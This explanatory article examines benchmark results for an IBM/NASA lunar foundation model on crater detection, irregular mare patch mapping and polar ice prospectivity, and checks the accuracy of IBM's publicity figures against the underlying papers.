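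(1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.69.

(The standard software smooths this calculation slightly.) A model loses points for craters it misses and for false alarms, especially confident ones.

The papers report three versions of this score:

- **AP@50** is the average precision when a match needs an IoU of at least 0.5.
- **AP@75** is the average precision when a match needs at least 0.75.
- **mAP**, or mean average precision, is the average over ten thresholds: 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and so on up to 0.95.

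The box in the example would count as a success at four of those ten thresholds. A model with an mAP of 0.25 may therefore find many more than a quarter of the craters but draw slightly inaccurate boxes around them.

### The 100-metre test

Patil and colleagues took 1,000 WAC tiles from the zones they had kept out of pretraining and used 800 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. Each tile has about 114 craters from Robbins's catalogue. The typical crater in the test tiles is about 1.7 kilometres, or 17 pixels, wide.

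The researchers used only images taken with the Sun between 60 and 80 degrees from overhead, which is good lighting for finding craters. Results will probably be worse on images taken near noon.

Each network trained for up to 100 passes through the data, stopping early if its validation score hadn't improved for 15 passes. These are the average test scores over five runs. The second column gives scores after training on half of the 800 tiles, and the other columns after training on all of them.

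| Model | mAP, half the data | mAP, all the data | AP@50, all | AP@75, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar model, LoRA | 0.2539 | 0.2581 | 0.6183 | 0.2263 |
| Lunar model, full fine-tuning | 0.2541 | 0.2537 | 0.6156 | 0.2174 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.2313 | 0.2420 | 0.6020 | 0.2028 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.2303 | 0.2396 | 0.6025 | 0.2014 |
| DaViT-B | 0.2250 | 0.2347 | 0.5981 | 0.1912 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.2266 | 0.2308 | 0.5830 | 0.1890 |
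| ViT-B MAE | 0.2167 | 0.2259 | 0.5834 | 0.1785 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1993 | 0.2148 | 0.5288 | 0.1762 |

When trained on all the data, the best version of the lunar model scores 0.0161 mAP higher than SwinV2-B, a lead of 6.7%. The standard deviation across the five runs was 0.0047 for SwinV2-B and 0.0017 for the lunar model, so the lead is very unlikely to come from chance variation between training runs. The lunar model did worse than every network in the table when its encoder was frozen, so the encoder needs some adaptation.

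The lunar model leads the other model by 2.7% at the looser threshold, AP@50, and by 11.6% at the stricter one, AP@75. It seems to be better mainly at placing and sizing its boxes, and only slightly better at detecting craters. More accurate boxes help geologists who count craters by size, because an error in a box's size becomes an error in the crater's measured diameter. But Fraccaro and colleagues did not test how well the model counts craters of each size, or what age a geologist would get from its counts.

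The labels come from the Robbins catalogue, which is missing small craters, and this affects all the scores. If a model correctly marks a 700-metre crater that Robbins left out, the scoring software counts it as a false alarm.

The tiles may also overlap. All 1,000 come from about a tenth of the Moon, or roughly 3.8 million square kilometres, and their areas add up to 2.6 million. If the team split them at random into training and test tiles, most test tiles would share some ground with a training tile. That would raise every network's score but might not change their ranking.

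### Where the 19% comes from

IBM says that at 100 metres per pixel the model "outperforms SwinV2-B by nearly 19% using just half the training data". IBM doesn't name the measure, and most readers would take the claim to mean that the lunar model had half the data and SwinV2-B had all of it. The scores from Fraccaro and colleagues don't support that reading. This table compares the lunar model, fully fine-tuned on half the data, with SwinV2-B trained on half the data and on all of it.

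| Measure | Lunar model, half | SwinV2-B, half | Lead | SwinV2-B, all | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.2541 | 0.2313 | 9.9% | 0.2420 | 5.0% |
| AP@50 | 0.6100 | 0.5849 | 4.3% | 0.6020 | 1.3% |
| AP@75 | 0.2213 | 0.1862 | 18.9% | 0.2028 | 9.1% |

The figure of nearly 19% matches the lunar model's lead on AP@75 when both models have half the data. The phrase "using just half the training data" describes both models, so the lunar model did not achieve this lead with less data than the other model. On mAP, which Fraccaro and colleagues used to choose among saved versions of each model, the lead is about half as large.

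IBM Research and Engadget each made the claim a little stronger when they repeated it. IBM Research described the rival as a Swin model "trained for crater detection", which is true only in that Fraccaro and colleagues had fine-tuned a general image model on the same tiles. Engadget dropped the word "nearly" and wrote that the new model beat the rival by 19 percent "while using half the training data".

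With 400 training tiles, the lunar model scored 5% higher in mAP than SwinV2-B did with 800. Someone building a crater detector at this scale could use the lunar model, label half as many tiles and get slightly better results.

That saving may be of little use for craters of this size, because Robbins's catalogue has two million of them. A team that wanted a better detector could use it to make more training tiles. The test also doesn't show what happens when labels are scarce, since half the training set still contains about 46,000 labelled craters.

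More training tiles might also shrink the lunar model's lead. When Fraccaro and colleagues doubled the training data, SwinV2-B's mAP rose by 4.6%, while the lunar model's rose by 1.7% with LoRA and did not rise with full fine-tuning. Two amounts of data are too few to show a trend, so the test is worth repeating with several thousand tiles. Needing fewer labels would help most with small craters, which have no global catalogue, but Fraccaro and colleagues did not run the half-data experiment on those.

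### The metre-scale test

Patil and colleagues had to make their own labels for small craters. They chose six of the sites that the orbiter had photographed repeatedly and picked images taken with the Sun about 50 to 80 degrees from overhead. In several study areas at each site, people circled every crater they could see, using an elevation map to help. The team then cut the areas into patches 256 pixels wide.

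| Model | mAP | Standard deviation over five runs | AP@50 | AP@75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.1552 | 0.0086 | 0.4586 | 0.1090 |
| Lunar model, LoRA | 0.1543 | 0.0098 | 0.4416 | 0.1072 |
| DaViT-B | 0.1501 | 0.0096 | 0.4620 | 0.0983 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.1464 | 0.0060 | 0.4400 | 0.0933 |
| Lunar model, full fine-tuning | 0.1460 | 0.0264 | 0.4565 | 0.0953 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1411 | 0.0036 | 0.4374 | 0.0895 |
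| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.1345 | 0.0085 | 0.3949 | 0.0783 |
| ViT-B MAE | 0.1236 | 0.0119 | 0.3798 | 0.0703 |

SwinV2-B and the lunar model with LoRA differ by 0.0009, about a tenth of either model's standard deviation, which Fraccaro and colleagues rightly call a tie. DaViT-B is close enough to count as tied with them. With full fine-tuning, the lunar model's results varied so much between runs that a user who trained it once could easily get 0.12 or 0.17, so LoRA looks like the safer choice.

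IBM fairly describes this result as "comparable accuracy", but adds that the lunar model offers "greater efficiency and lower fine-tuning costs". LoRA saves memory by training far fewer weights, but every image still has to pass through the whole encoder, and Fraccaro and colleagues report no fine-tuning times or costs. They also didn't try LoRA on SwinV2-B, so it's unknown whether the saving is specific to the lunar model or would be available with any of these networks.

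IBM also says that researchers can now "identify, contextualize, and classify" craters at this scale. Both crater tests have only one category, "crater", so they measure whether a model can find craters but not whether it can classify them, for example as fresh or worn.

#### Why the scores are low

All the networks scored much lower here than in the 100-metre test. Patil and colleagues attribute this to dense fields of small craters close to the limit of what the images can show. For the same number of pixels, the metre-scale images have four to five times as many labelled craters as the WAC tiles. Small craters also need more precise boxes, as the IoU example shows. With LoRA, the lunar model's score falls by about three-quarters between AP@50 and AP@75, compared with a little under two-thirds in the 100-metre test, so much of the problem seems to be inaccurate boxes.

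Small craters are harder to find in coarser images. People labelled some sites at five metres per pixel, including the place where a spent rocket stage from Apollo 15 hit the Moon. A ten-metre crater is only two pixels wide at that resolution, half the size of the smallest preset box. The lunar model also had no pretraining images at five metres per pixel.

The labellers also followed two different rules. They marked craters of every size on some patches, but only those at least ten metres wide on others. Unless the scoring software allows for this, a model loses points for correctly finding a six-metre crater on a patch with the ten-metre minimum. Patil and colleagues warn users to take the difference into account, but neither paper explains whether the published scores do.

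#### Two versions of the labels

The two papers describe this test set differently.

| | Fraccaro and colleagues | Patil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 766 | 408 |
| Labelled craters | 97,104 | 57,611 |
| Training / validation / test patches | 645 / 59 / 62 | 289 / 56 / 63 |
| Study areas per site | 4–6 | 5–9 |
| Width of a study area | 1,024 pixels | 1,024 metres |

Both papers nevertheless give identical scores for ResNet-50 and SwinV2-B, to four decimal places. Those scores must come from the same training runs, so at least one paper describes the wrong set for its scores. The widths don't agree either, because at five metres per pixel, an area 1,024 metres wide would be only 205 pixels across, too narrow to hold a single patch.

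This doesn't change the tie, since every network in the comparison used the same labels, but it could make the result harder to reproduce. According to Patil and colleagues, the released set has 408 patches, and a team that trains on 289 of them may not match scores from networks trained on 645.

### What ground the tests cover

Judging by the coordinates in their catalogue codes, the six hand-labelled sites all lie within about 21 degrees of the equator. None is near the poles, where NASA most wants small craters mapped. The sites cover several kinds of ground, including highlands, the debris around King crater, the Apollo 17 landing area and the bright swirl called Reiner Gamma.

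Lighting is the bigger obstacle. The Moon's axis tilts by only about 1.5 degrees, so at 85 degrees latitude the Sun is always at least about 83.5 degrees from overhead. Neither test covers Sun angles beyond about 80 degrees from overhead, which excludes level ground beyond roughly 81.5 degrees latitude. This applies even to the 100-metre test, which draws on a global catalogue. Crater floors in permanent shadow would be harder still. The lunar model may cope well with very low light, since it takes the Sun's position as an input, but neither crater test measures this.

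It is also unclear whether the metre-scale test measures performance at new sites. Patil and colleagues write that they assigned whole study areas to training or testing, which keeps overlapping patches together but allows areas from the same site to appear in both sets. Fraccaro and colleagues write that the team also separated the data by site. If Patil and colleagues' description is correct, a network could learn what the Apollo 17 site looks like from one study area and then be tested on another a short distance away.

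The lunar model probably also benefited from pretraining on some of the same terrain. Since it only tied with SwinV2-B, this overlap can't have produced a false win, but without it the lunar model might have scored slightly lower than SwinV2-B.

### The crater from a rocket crash

One of IBM's examples involves a crater that was five weeks old when the model came out. *Falcon 9 Impact!*, by the team that runs the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter's cameras, describes how people found it. The upper stage of a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket hit the Moon on 5 August 2026. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had estimated where it would land. Within hours, controllers in South Korea photographed the spot with their Danuri orbiter, compared the image with older ones, and saw a new crater.

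The Korean team provided better coordinates, and on 11 August the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter took five images of the site on successive orbits. The crater is 18 metres wide and less than three metres deep. It has a V-shaped pattern of debris, which the LROC team links to the rocket's low angle of approach, about 31 degrees from the horizontal.

IBM's Bernabé-Moreno told Engadget that the model detected the new crater at its first attempt, although it lies very close to an older one. An image from IBM Research shows the new crater in red among documented craters in blue.

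This is a nice demonstration but weak evidence, because it involves only one crater and IBM doesn't report how many other craters in the image the model missed or how many false alarms it gave. The conditions were also favourable. The site is about 19 degrees north of the equator, the Sun was around 70 degrees from overhead, and the crater would be 18 pixels wide at one metre per pixel, which is large for the metre-scale test.

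A detector that looks at one photograph can find a crater but can't tell whether it is new. That requires comparing the result with an earlier image or a list of known craters, and no global catalogue covers craters as small as 18 metres. IBM hasn't explained how it made the comparison, and neither technical paper mentions the example.

Finding new craters across the Moon by comparing photographs would need a much more reliable detector. Suppose a patch has 140 old craters, and a detector finds 80% of them in a photograph taken before an impact and 80% in one taken after. If its misses in the two photographs were unrelated, about 22 old craters would be detected only in the later one, and each would look new. A detector would tend to miss the same faint craters both times, which would lower that number, but a change in lighting would raise it again. The Danuri team avoided this problem in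 August because it already knew where to look.

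## How well does it outline irregular mare patches, the Moon's puzzling lava features?

The lunar model outlines small irregular mare patches about as well as the best ordinary image models. Its best version leads the strongest of them by 0.4%, much less than either model's score varies between training runs. The 3% lead IBM reports is over SwinV2-B, which came third among the ordinary models. Good outlines would help geologists count and locate the patches, but not determine the lava's age, which is what makes the patches interesting.

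### A new-looking hollow on an old volcano

Geologists noticed the first patch, Ina, in photographs that the Apollo 15 crew took from orbit in 1971. Ina is a hollow about two by three kilometres across at the top of a volcano. Ronald Evans saw it from Apollo 17 the following year and said it was "like nothing I have ever seen before", as Qiao and colleagues (2021) recount in *Ina Lunar Irregular Mare Patch Mission Concepts*.

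Ina has smooth mounds that stand 2 to 20 metres above a rough floor strewn with blocks, with sharp edges between the mounds and the floor. Small impacts gradually wear down edges and blocks on the Moon, so Ina looks young, but the volcano beneath it is about 3.5 billion years old.

### The case for recent eruptions

Braden, Stopar and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence for basaltic volcanism on the Moon*, searched NAC images for similar ground and listed 70 patches between 100 metres and five kilometres long. They counted craters at least ten metres wide on the smooth ground of the three largest patches.

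| Patch | Area counted | Craters per square kilometre | Age from the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy-5 | 1.3 km² | 202 | 58 million years |
| Ina | 1.7 km² | 137 | 33 million years |
| Sosigenes | 4.5 km² | 64 | 18 million years |

The debris around North Ray crater has 180 such craters per square kilometre, and Apollo samples date it to about 50 million years ago. Ina and Sosigenes have a lower density of craters, so they should be younger, provided that craters form and survive there as they do on the debris.

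A patch near the large crater Aristarchus lies on rubble from the Aristarchus impact, which crater counts date to between 150 and 190 million years ago. The rubble would have destroyed the patch's metre-scale detail if the patch had been there first, so the patch's surface must be younger than the impact. This argument doesn't depend on counting craters on the patch itself, but it dates the surface and not necessarily the lava.

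The same impact makes craters of different sizes in hard and loose ground. Braden and colleagues estimated that this could change the ages calculated for the patches by up to 85 million years, which would still make them very recent. They also wrote that confirming the ages would require samples.

*Low crater frequencies and low model ages in lunar maria* (2018) reports similar ages from a later crater count, with 22 million years for Sosigenes and 46 million for another patch, Nubium. But it also reports an age of only 8.6 million years for part of a wrinkle ridge. Such ridges form when old lava buckles, not when new lava erupts, so a low crater count can also mean that something has erased craters.

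### The case for ancient foam

Le Qiao, James Head, Lionel Wilson and others think the mounds are as old as the volcano. In their account, magma rises slowly at the end of an eruption, which gives its gas time to form bubbles. The last lava to squeeze out is a foam that can be 95% empty space. A rock that hits the hardened foam mostly crushes the bubbles beneath it and throws little material sideways. Qiao and colleagues estimate that the resulting crater would be 20% to 30% as wide as one in ordinary lunar soil.

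That would greatly reduce the count, because small craters far outnumber large ones. In the 2018 count at Sosigenes, halving the minimum crater size multiplies the number of craters by about 7.5. At that ratio, shrinking every crater to 30% of its normal width would cut the number over ten metres wide to about 1/33 of what it would otherwise be. Shrinking them to 20% would cut it to about 1/106. If impacts came at a constant rate, Ina's estimated age would rise from 33 million years to about 1.1 billion in the first case and 3.5 billion in the second. By this rough calculation, foam can reconcile Ina's crater count with the age of its volcano only if it shrinks craters by the most that Qiao and colleagues propose.

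Their account fits the usual history of the Moon's interior, which has been cooling for billions of years. Eruptions within the last 100 million years would instead require a hotter interior, with more of the radioactive elements that heat it. Parts of the crust might also have to stretch to let magma through. About half of the patches that Braden and colleagues listed lie outside the region where those elements are most common at the surface, so the extra heat would have to be widespread.

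Some physical evidence also supports the foam explanation. Temperature measurements suggest that Ina's mounds consist of loose material, and radar shows fine-grained ground with few blocks at Cauchy-5. But the extreme porosity is inferred from calculations of how magma rises, and loose, fine-grained ground could have other causes.

### Old lava with a young surface

Two recent studies favour a third explanation, in which the lava is old but something has renewed its surface. *Constraining Formation Hypotheses for Irregular Mare Patches on the Moon* (Vannier, Horgan and colleagues, 2024) examined the sunlight that patches reflect at different wavelengths and found that neither a recent eruption nor exposed foam matched the results.

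Shkuratov, Kaydash and Head (2026) proposed how the surface at Maskelyne, a patch about 2.5 kilometres long, could have been renewed. In their account, a lava lake cooled from the top down, forming a solid roof. The lava underneath then drained, and the roof stood on pillars for a few billion years until an impact and moonquakes brought it down. The collapse destroyed many of the craters on the mounds and left the rubble that forms the rough floor.

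Optical measurements, some from Korea's Danuri orbiter, fit this account. The mounds have about the same composition as the surrounding plain, while the floor has more titanium and larger grains. Head worked on this paper and had earlier helped develop the foam explanation, which suggests that researchers who think the lava is old have not settled on one mechanism.

There is also new evidence for late eruptions, though not at the patches. In *Returned samples indicate volcanism on the Moon 120 million years ago*, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined about 3,000 glass beads in soil that China's Chang'e-5 mission brought back. If the 120-million-year date is right, the Moon could still produce eruptions long after volcanism is usually thought to have ended, a billion years ago, and the main objection to young patches becomes weaker.

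In a caption for a picture of the model's output, IBM Research wrote that the patch shown "is thought to contain some of the Moon's youngest volcanic rock." Some geologists do think so, but others would say that only the surface is young.

Dating the rock directly could settle the matter for Ina. The Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) leads DIMPLE, a $50 million set of instruments that NASA selected in July 2023 to do this from a lander and rover (SwRI, 2023). Sarah Braden, who led the 2014 study, gave an update in a June 2025 conference talk, *Dating the Irregular Mare Patch Ina*.

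### What better outlines would add

Better outlines of small patches would do little to help date them, because they are too small to hold many craters. At Ina's crater density, a patch 100 metres square would have only one or two craters over ten metres wide. A patch 256 metres square, the largest that fits in one test image, would have about nine. Braden and colleagues had more than 200 on each of the three patches they dated.

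Geologists could combine crater counts across a cluster of small patches if they had a good outline of each one. They would also need to separate the smooth ground from the rough, because the published ages come only from the smooth ground. The lunar model as tested can't separate the two, because it labels each pixel only as "patch" or "not patch".

Outlines would be more useful for studying where the patches occur. About 70% of those that Braden and colleagues listed lie in two areas. They found none on the far side of the Moon, where they expected about three if patches were equally common on all the lava plains.

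*Lunar irregular mare patches* (Qiao, Head and colleagues, 2020) later listed 91 patches, most of them on lava more than three billion years old. The foam explanation predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence for it because most of the Moon's lava is that old. A thorough search of the younger lava plains and the far side would be more informative, and software could do much of the searching.

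Even a complete map of the patches would not settle the dispute over their age, because a recent lava flow, a mound of old foam and a collapsed roof could all have the same outline.

### How the test was made

Fraccaro and colleagues started with the 2,623 outlines in Hargitai and Brož's 2024 catalogue, *Clusters of Irregular Patches on the Moon*. The number is much larger than 70 or 91 at least partly because the catalogue outlines small patches separately, whereas Braden and colleagues mapped a cluster of them as a single point.

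The final dataset has 130 NAC images, each 256 pixels and about 256 metres wide. Every image comes with a mask, a second image that marks which pixels belong to a patch. Patil and colleagues describe the masks as hand-labelled. The team used 100 images for training, 20 for validation and ten for testing.

Neither paper explains how the team got from about 2,500 usable outlines to 130 images, or whether the test images show different clusters from the training images. If a test patch lies next to a training patch, the test is easier than mapping a new area.

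#### Masks in the wrong place

The catalogue's outlines didn't always line up with the images. Software places a NAC image on a map using the spacecraft's recorded position and the direction the camera was pointing. From 50 kilometres up, an error of 0.03 degrees in that direction moves the image by about 26 metres. Specialists can correct such errors by matching overlapping images to each other and to elevation maps, but most NAC images have not been corrected this way. An outline that fits one image can therefore be tens of metres off on another.

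That is a large error for features this small. If a patch is 100 metres square and its mask is 30 metres too far to the right, a model that outlined the patch perfectly would get an IoU (the shared area divided by the total area) of only 0.54.

Fraccaro and colleagues corrected the positions of some outlines by hand but do not estimate the remaining error. They suggest making future tests from images that the camera team has already aligned. The outlines would still involve some judgement, because many patches fade gradually into the surrounding plain and two careful geologists could draw the edge in different places.

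#### No large patches

The team left out about 100 patches that were too big to fit in a 256-metre image. An image from the middle of a large patch might contain no edge, and an image of its edge would show only part of its shape.

This removed only about 4% of the outlines, but a much larger share of the ground that patches cover. The smooth ground at Sosigenes covers as much area as about 69 test images. A patch as large as Ina is also far over the limit, so the test doesn't show how well the model would outline the kind of patch geologists have tried to date.

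### The scores

The networks trained for 600 passes through the 100 training images, and most used the same type of task head. Fraccaro and colleagues scored them by IoU, as in the crater tests, but compared the exact pixels instead of boxes. They also give a second score, F1:

F1 = 2 × correctly marked pixels ÷ (pixels the model marked + pixels in the mask).

Suppose a patch covers 10,000 pixels and a model marks 12,000, of which 8,000 are correct. The model has missed a fifth of the patch, and a third of the pixels it marked are wrong. The two areas together cover 14,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 ÷ 14,000, or 0.571. F1 is twice the number of correct pixels divided by the sum of the two areas, which is 16,000 ÷ 22,000, or 0.727. These are almost exactly the lunar model's best scores, so the example gives an idea of how accurate its outlines are.

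F1 doesn't add independent evidence because, for any one map, it equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU). The map with the higher IoU therefore always has the higher F1. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Model | IoU | Standard deviation of IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar model, frozen encoder | 0.5709 | 0.0114 | 0.7268 |
| Lunar model, full fine-tuning | 0.5693 | 0.0114 | 0.7255 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.5687 | 0.0181 | 0.7249 |
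| DaViT-B | 0.5623 | 0.0055 | 0.7198 |
| Lunar model, LoRA | 0.5593 | 0.0137 | 0.7173 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.5555 | 0.0159 | 0.7141 |
| ViT-B MAE | 0.5541 | 0.0369 | 0.7125 |
| SegFormer | 0.5475 | 0.0099 | 0.7076 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.5374 | 0.0197 | 0.6989 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 0.5154 | 0.0180 | 0.6801 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.4731 | 0.0114 | 0.6423 |

The top seven models' scores differ by less than 0.02, and Fraccaro and colleagues call the top results comparable. ResNet-50, an old network, did clearly worse than the rest, except for the copy of the lunar model with no pretraining, which did much worse still, at 0.3142.

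The test set has only ten images, so if each counts equally, a change of 0.15 in one image's IoU moves the average by 0.015, about the lunar model's entire lead over SwinV2-B. Testing on a hundred more patches would help rank these models more than repeating the training another hundred times.

### IBM's 3%

IBM Research wrote that the lunar model beat "a task-specific Swin model by 3%" while offering similar accuracy at "lower cost". The figure matches the lead of the frozen version over SwinV2-B:

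(0.5709 − 0.5555) ÷ 0.5555 ≈ 2.8%.

The lead depends heavily on which versions and which rivals one compares.

| Lunar model | Lead over SwinV2-B | Lead over ConvNeXtV2-B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| LoRA | 0.7% | −1.7% |

IBM therefore compared the best of its three versions with SwinV2-B, which was not the best rival. IBM did use SwinV2-B consistently throughout its publicity, and that model was the strongest or joint strongest ordinary model in both crater tests. But a reader deciding whether to use the lunar model for this task needs the 0.4% figure.

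The same article describes LoRA as the way the researchers fine-tuned the model, but the 3% did not come from the LoRA version, which performed slightly worse than two of the ordinary models.

SegFormer and DeepLabV3+ are designed to outline objects, so the term "task-specific" fits them better than SwinV2-B. The lunar model outperformed them by about 4% and 11%, respectively, which is more than its lead over SwinV2-B.

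The claim of "lower cost" may be true of training, since a frozen encoder's weights aren't updated. But Fraccaro and colleagues didn't try freezing SwinV2-B, which might have saved as much computation.

### Larger patches and false alarms

Fraccaro and colleagues compared the models' maps of four patches by eye. The maps looked broadly alike, but the lunar model tended to mark slightly larger areas. In one example, it therefore marked parts of a patch that all the other models shown had missed. The researchers warn that marking larger areas might also produce more false positives, where the model marks ordinary ground as patch.

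The paper doesn't report missed pixels and wrongly marked pixels separately, so it is hard to say how strongly the model tends to mark too much ground. This tendency might help someone looking for unknown patches, because a geologist can delete a false patch in seconds but may never see one that the model missed. It would cause trouble for dating, which relies on crater density. If an outline were 20% too large and the extra ground had no craters, the measured density would fall by a sixth and the patch would seem younger. If the extra ground were old, heavily cratered plain, the patch would seem older.

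The test is also weak evidence of how the model would perform in a search. The team made the images from catalogued patches, but almost all of the Moon has no patches. The lava plains on the near side cover nearly six million square kilometres, or about 90 million images of this size. If a model marked a false patch in 1% of them, it would produce about 900,000 false patches, compared with 2,623 outlines in the catalogue. Anyone planning such a search would first have to test the model on many images of ground without patches.

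### Other volcanic features

Irregular mare patches are the only volcanic features in the tests. Fraccaro and colleagues did not test whether the model can trace ordinary lava flows, find volcanic domes or map the boundaries of the maria, although these make up far more of the Moon's volcanic record. A good score on patches doesn't necessarily mean the model would do well on these other features. A mare boundary, for example, can run for hundreds of kilometres and would suit the WAC images better, but the patch test used only NAC images.

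SomBench contains some of the data a wider test would need, including about 4,000 NAC images of particular features, such as deposits from explosive eruptions, and a US Geological Survey geologic map that divides the Moon into 43 types of ground. The map could supply labels for mare boundaries, but its scale is 1:5,000,000, so one millimetre represents five kilometres. Someone would again have to outline individual flows and domes by hand.

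## Does it show where the ice is?

No, the lunar model shows how favourable each place is for ice according to a formula that experts wrote, and nobody has yet checked that formula against ice in the ground. The model copies the formula's map more closely than any of the ordinary image models. This is its clearest advantage in the four tests and the source of IBM's 22% and 23% figures. But the model is given the same eight maps that the formula uses, so a good score shows only that it has learned the formula well.

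### The evidence for polar ice

Neutrons supply the broadest evidence. Cosmic rays knock neutrons out of atoms in the soil, and some escape into space. A hydrogen nucleus weighs almost the same as a neutron, so it slows neutrons much more effectively than heavier atoms do, and fewer medium-speed neutrons escape from soil rich in hydrogen. Lunar Prospector found this shortfall near the poles. The method works in the dark and reaches tens of centimetres down, but it can't distinguish water from solar wind hydrogen lodged in grains of soil. The neutron map is also very coarse, with each pixel covering about 3,900 pixels of the maps in the ice test.

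The most direct evidence came on 9 October 2009, when NASA's LCROSS mission deliberately crashed an empty rocket stage into permanently shadowed ground in Cabeus, a crater near the south pole. A small spacecraft followed it down and analysed the light from the debris. Anthony Colaprete's team estimated that water made up 5.6% of the soil by mass, with an uncertainty of 2.9 percentage points. This is good evidence for water at one spot, but we can infer little from it about the rest of Cabeus, let alone other craters.

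In 2018, Shuai Li and colleagues reported signs of frost on the Moon's surface. An infrared instrument on India's Chandrayaan-1 had recorded the faint light that sunlit slopes scatter into shadowed craters, and they searched that light for ice's absorption pattern. They found it in only about 3.5% of the ground cold enough to keep ice. Infrared light reaches no deeper than the top few millimetres, so other places could have ice underneath. Still, mapping ice by temperature can mislead, because a place can be cold enough for ice and have none.

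Radar is the most disputed evidence, though IBM's account does not suggest this. IBM Research wrote that the radar on Chandrayaan-1 "detected ice in 40 small craters near the north pole." The radar sent out waves that rotate as they travel. One bounce off smooth ground reverses the rotation, but a wave that bounces many times inside thick, clean ice can return with its original rotation. Scientists compare the two kinds of echo to get the circular polarisation ratio. In the 40 craters, the ratio was high inside the rim and low outside it.

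Jumbled boulders can also make the waves bounce more than once. Patil and colleagues, whose dataset includes maps from a similar radar on the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, warn that high ratios are "not uniquely diagnostic of water ice" and advise against using the radar map alone to find ice. In 2013, Wenzhe Fa and Yuzhen Cai found the same pattern in craters far from the poles, where sunlight would have removed any ice long ago. The 40 craters are therefore candidates for ice. NASA's estimate of 600 million tonnes assumes that the signal does come from ice and that the ice is at least a couple of metres thick.

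A more recent result suggests ice could survive in places too small for the existing maps to show. In March 2025, K. Durga Prasad and colleagues published temperatures from India's Chandrayaan-3 lander, which stands at about 69 degrees south. The soil reached 82°C on a slope tilted six degrees towards the Sun, but only about 59°C on level ground a metre away. Slopes facing away from the Sun should be colder still. A temperature map with pixels hundreds of metres wide averages out these differences.

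None of these instruments has produced a detailed map of the ice, so researchers have instead used observations from orbit to work out where ice would survive if it had arrived.

### The map that the model copies

Geologists looking for ore can't drill everywhere, so they combine maps of rocks, faults and chemistry to pick out promising ground. In *Prospectivity modeling of the NASA VIPER landing site at Mons Mouton*, Coyan, Siegler and colleagues (2025) used this approach to estimate where ice is most likely in the top metre of soil around Mons Mouton, a broad, flat-topped mountain near the Moon's south pole. The US Geological Survey, where Coyan works, describes the result as the first mineral prospectivity map of another world. It says the most promising places include the floors of the Jaci, Masina and Dawa craters.

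On Earth, geologists can often check which conditions occur alongside known deposits. There are no known lunar deposits to learn from, so Coyan and colleagues assumed plausible relationships between ice and each of eight layers.

| Layer | What it records | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Ice-stability depth | How deep ice must lie to survive | Heat model |
| Maximum temperature | The hottest the surface gets | Heat model |
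| Permanent shadow | Whether the Sun ever rises above the local horizon | Elevation map |
| Distance to permanent shadow | How far it is to the nearest such ground | Elevation map |
| Density of permanent shadow | How much of the surrounding ground is in permanent shadow | Elevation map |
| Slope | How steep the ground is | Elevation map |
| Aspect | Which way the slope faces | Elevation map |
| Curvature | Whether the ground is hollow or humped | Elevation map |

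The distance and density layers allow for a "halo" of ice around shadowed ground, in case some process has moved or mixed ice beyond the shadow's edge.

All eight layers come from an elevation map and a computer model of how heat moves through the ground, calibrated with temperatures measured by the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter. But the formula uses no hydrogen measurements, infrared signs of frost or radar echoes. The resulting map therefore shows where conditions are suitable for ice, and it could give a high score to a crater that has never held any.

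#### From eight layers to one score

Coyan and colleagues combined the layers with fuzzy logic, which uses degrees of truth instead of a plain yes or no. In their work on choosing sites, Rongier and Pankratius describe converting every layer to a scale from 0 (highly unfavourable) to 1 (highly favourable), then combining the values at each point on the map.

Suppose an expert gives maximum temperature a value of 1 wherever the ground never gets warmer than −160°C and 0 wherever it reaches −60°C, with a straight line in between. A cell (one square of the map) that peaks at −140°C then gets

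(−60 − (−140)) ÷ 100 = 0.8.

The expert chooses such a rule for each layer. In this invented example, the cell is on a shadowed crater floor and gets these eight values:

- ice-stability depth 0.9
- maximum temperature 0.8
- permanent shadow 0.9
- distance to permanent shadow 0.9
- density of permanent shadow 0.6
- slope 0.8
- aspect 0.5
- curvature 0.5.

Esri, which makes the mapping software ArcGIS, offers five ways to combine them. For this cell, the results range from almost 0 to almost 1.

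| Operator | Calculation | Score for the cell |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The lowest value | 0.50 |
| OR | The highest value | 0.90 |
| Product | All the values multiplied together | 0.07 |
| Sum | 1 minus the product of (1 − each value) | 1.00 |
| Gamma | Sum^γ × Product^(1 − γ), here with γ = 0.9 | 0.77 |

AND suits a case where one bad condition rules a place out, and OR suits one where a single good condition is enough. Product lowers the score for every value below 1, so eight fairly good values give a very low score. Sum combines the same eight values into a very high score. Gamma is a compromise between product and sum, and the expert sets the balance. If γ were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the cell would score 0.45.

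Fraccaro and colleagues describe the target of their test as a "knowledge-driven fuzzy overlay" of the eight inputs. Neither they nor Patil and colleagues name the operator or give the rule for each layer, so readers can't recalculate the target from the two papers.

Whichever operator is used, a score of 0.77 means that a place rates well on the expert's scale, not that it has a 77% chance of ice. *Prospectivity Modeling of the NASA VIPER Landing Site at Mons Mouton* (Cowing, 2025) reproduces the finished map, which uses four levels: highly prospective, favourable, permissive and nonprospective. These levels are a better guide to what the score can support than a number with two decimal places.

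The layers also overlap in what they measure. Permanent shadow makes ground cold, and cold ground keeps ice near the surface, so a deep polar crater gets credit for much the same thing several times. Patil and colleagues defend the separate shadow layer by arguing that permanent shadow may matter for reasons other than temperature. That is reasonable, but without measurements, how much extra weight it deserves is a matter of judgement.

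#### From one mountain to both poles

Coyan and colleagues made their map for one area and planned to adjust it almost in real time as NASA's VIPER rover sent back data from Mons Mouton. They would then use the corrected map to extend the rover's findings across the poles.

The version in SomBench already covers the ground within ten degrees of both poles. Engadget reported that NASA and IBM made their comparison map themselves by following a published scientific workflow. If so, they have extended the formula to a far larger area before anyone could correct it.

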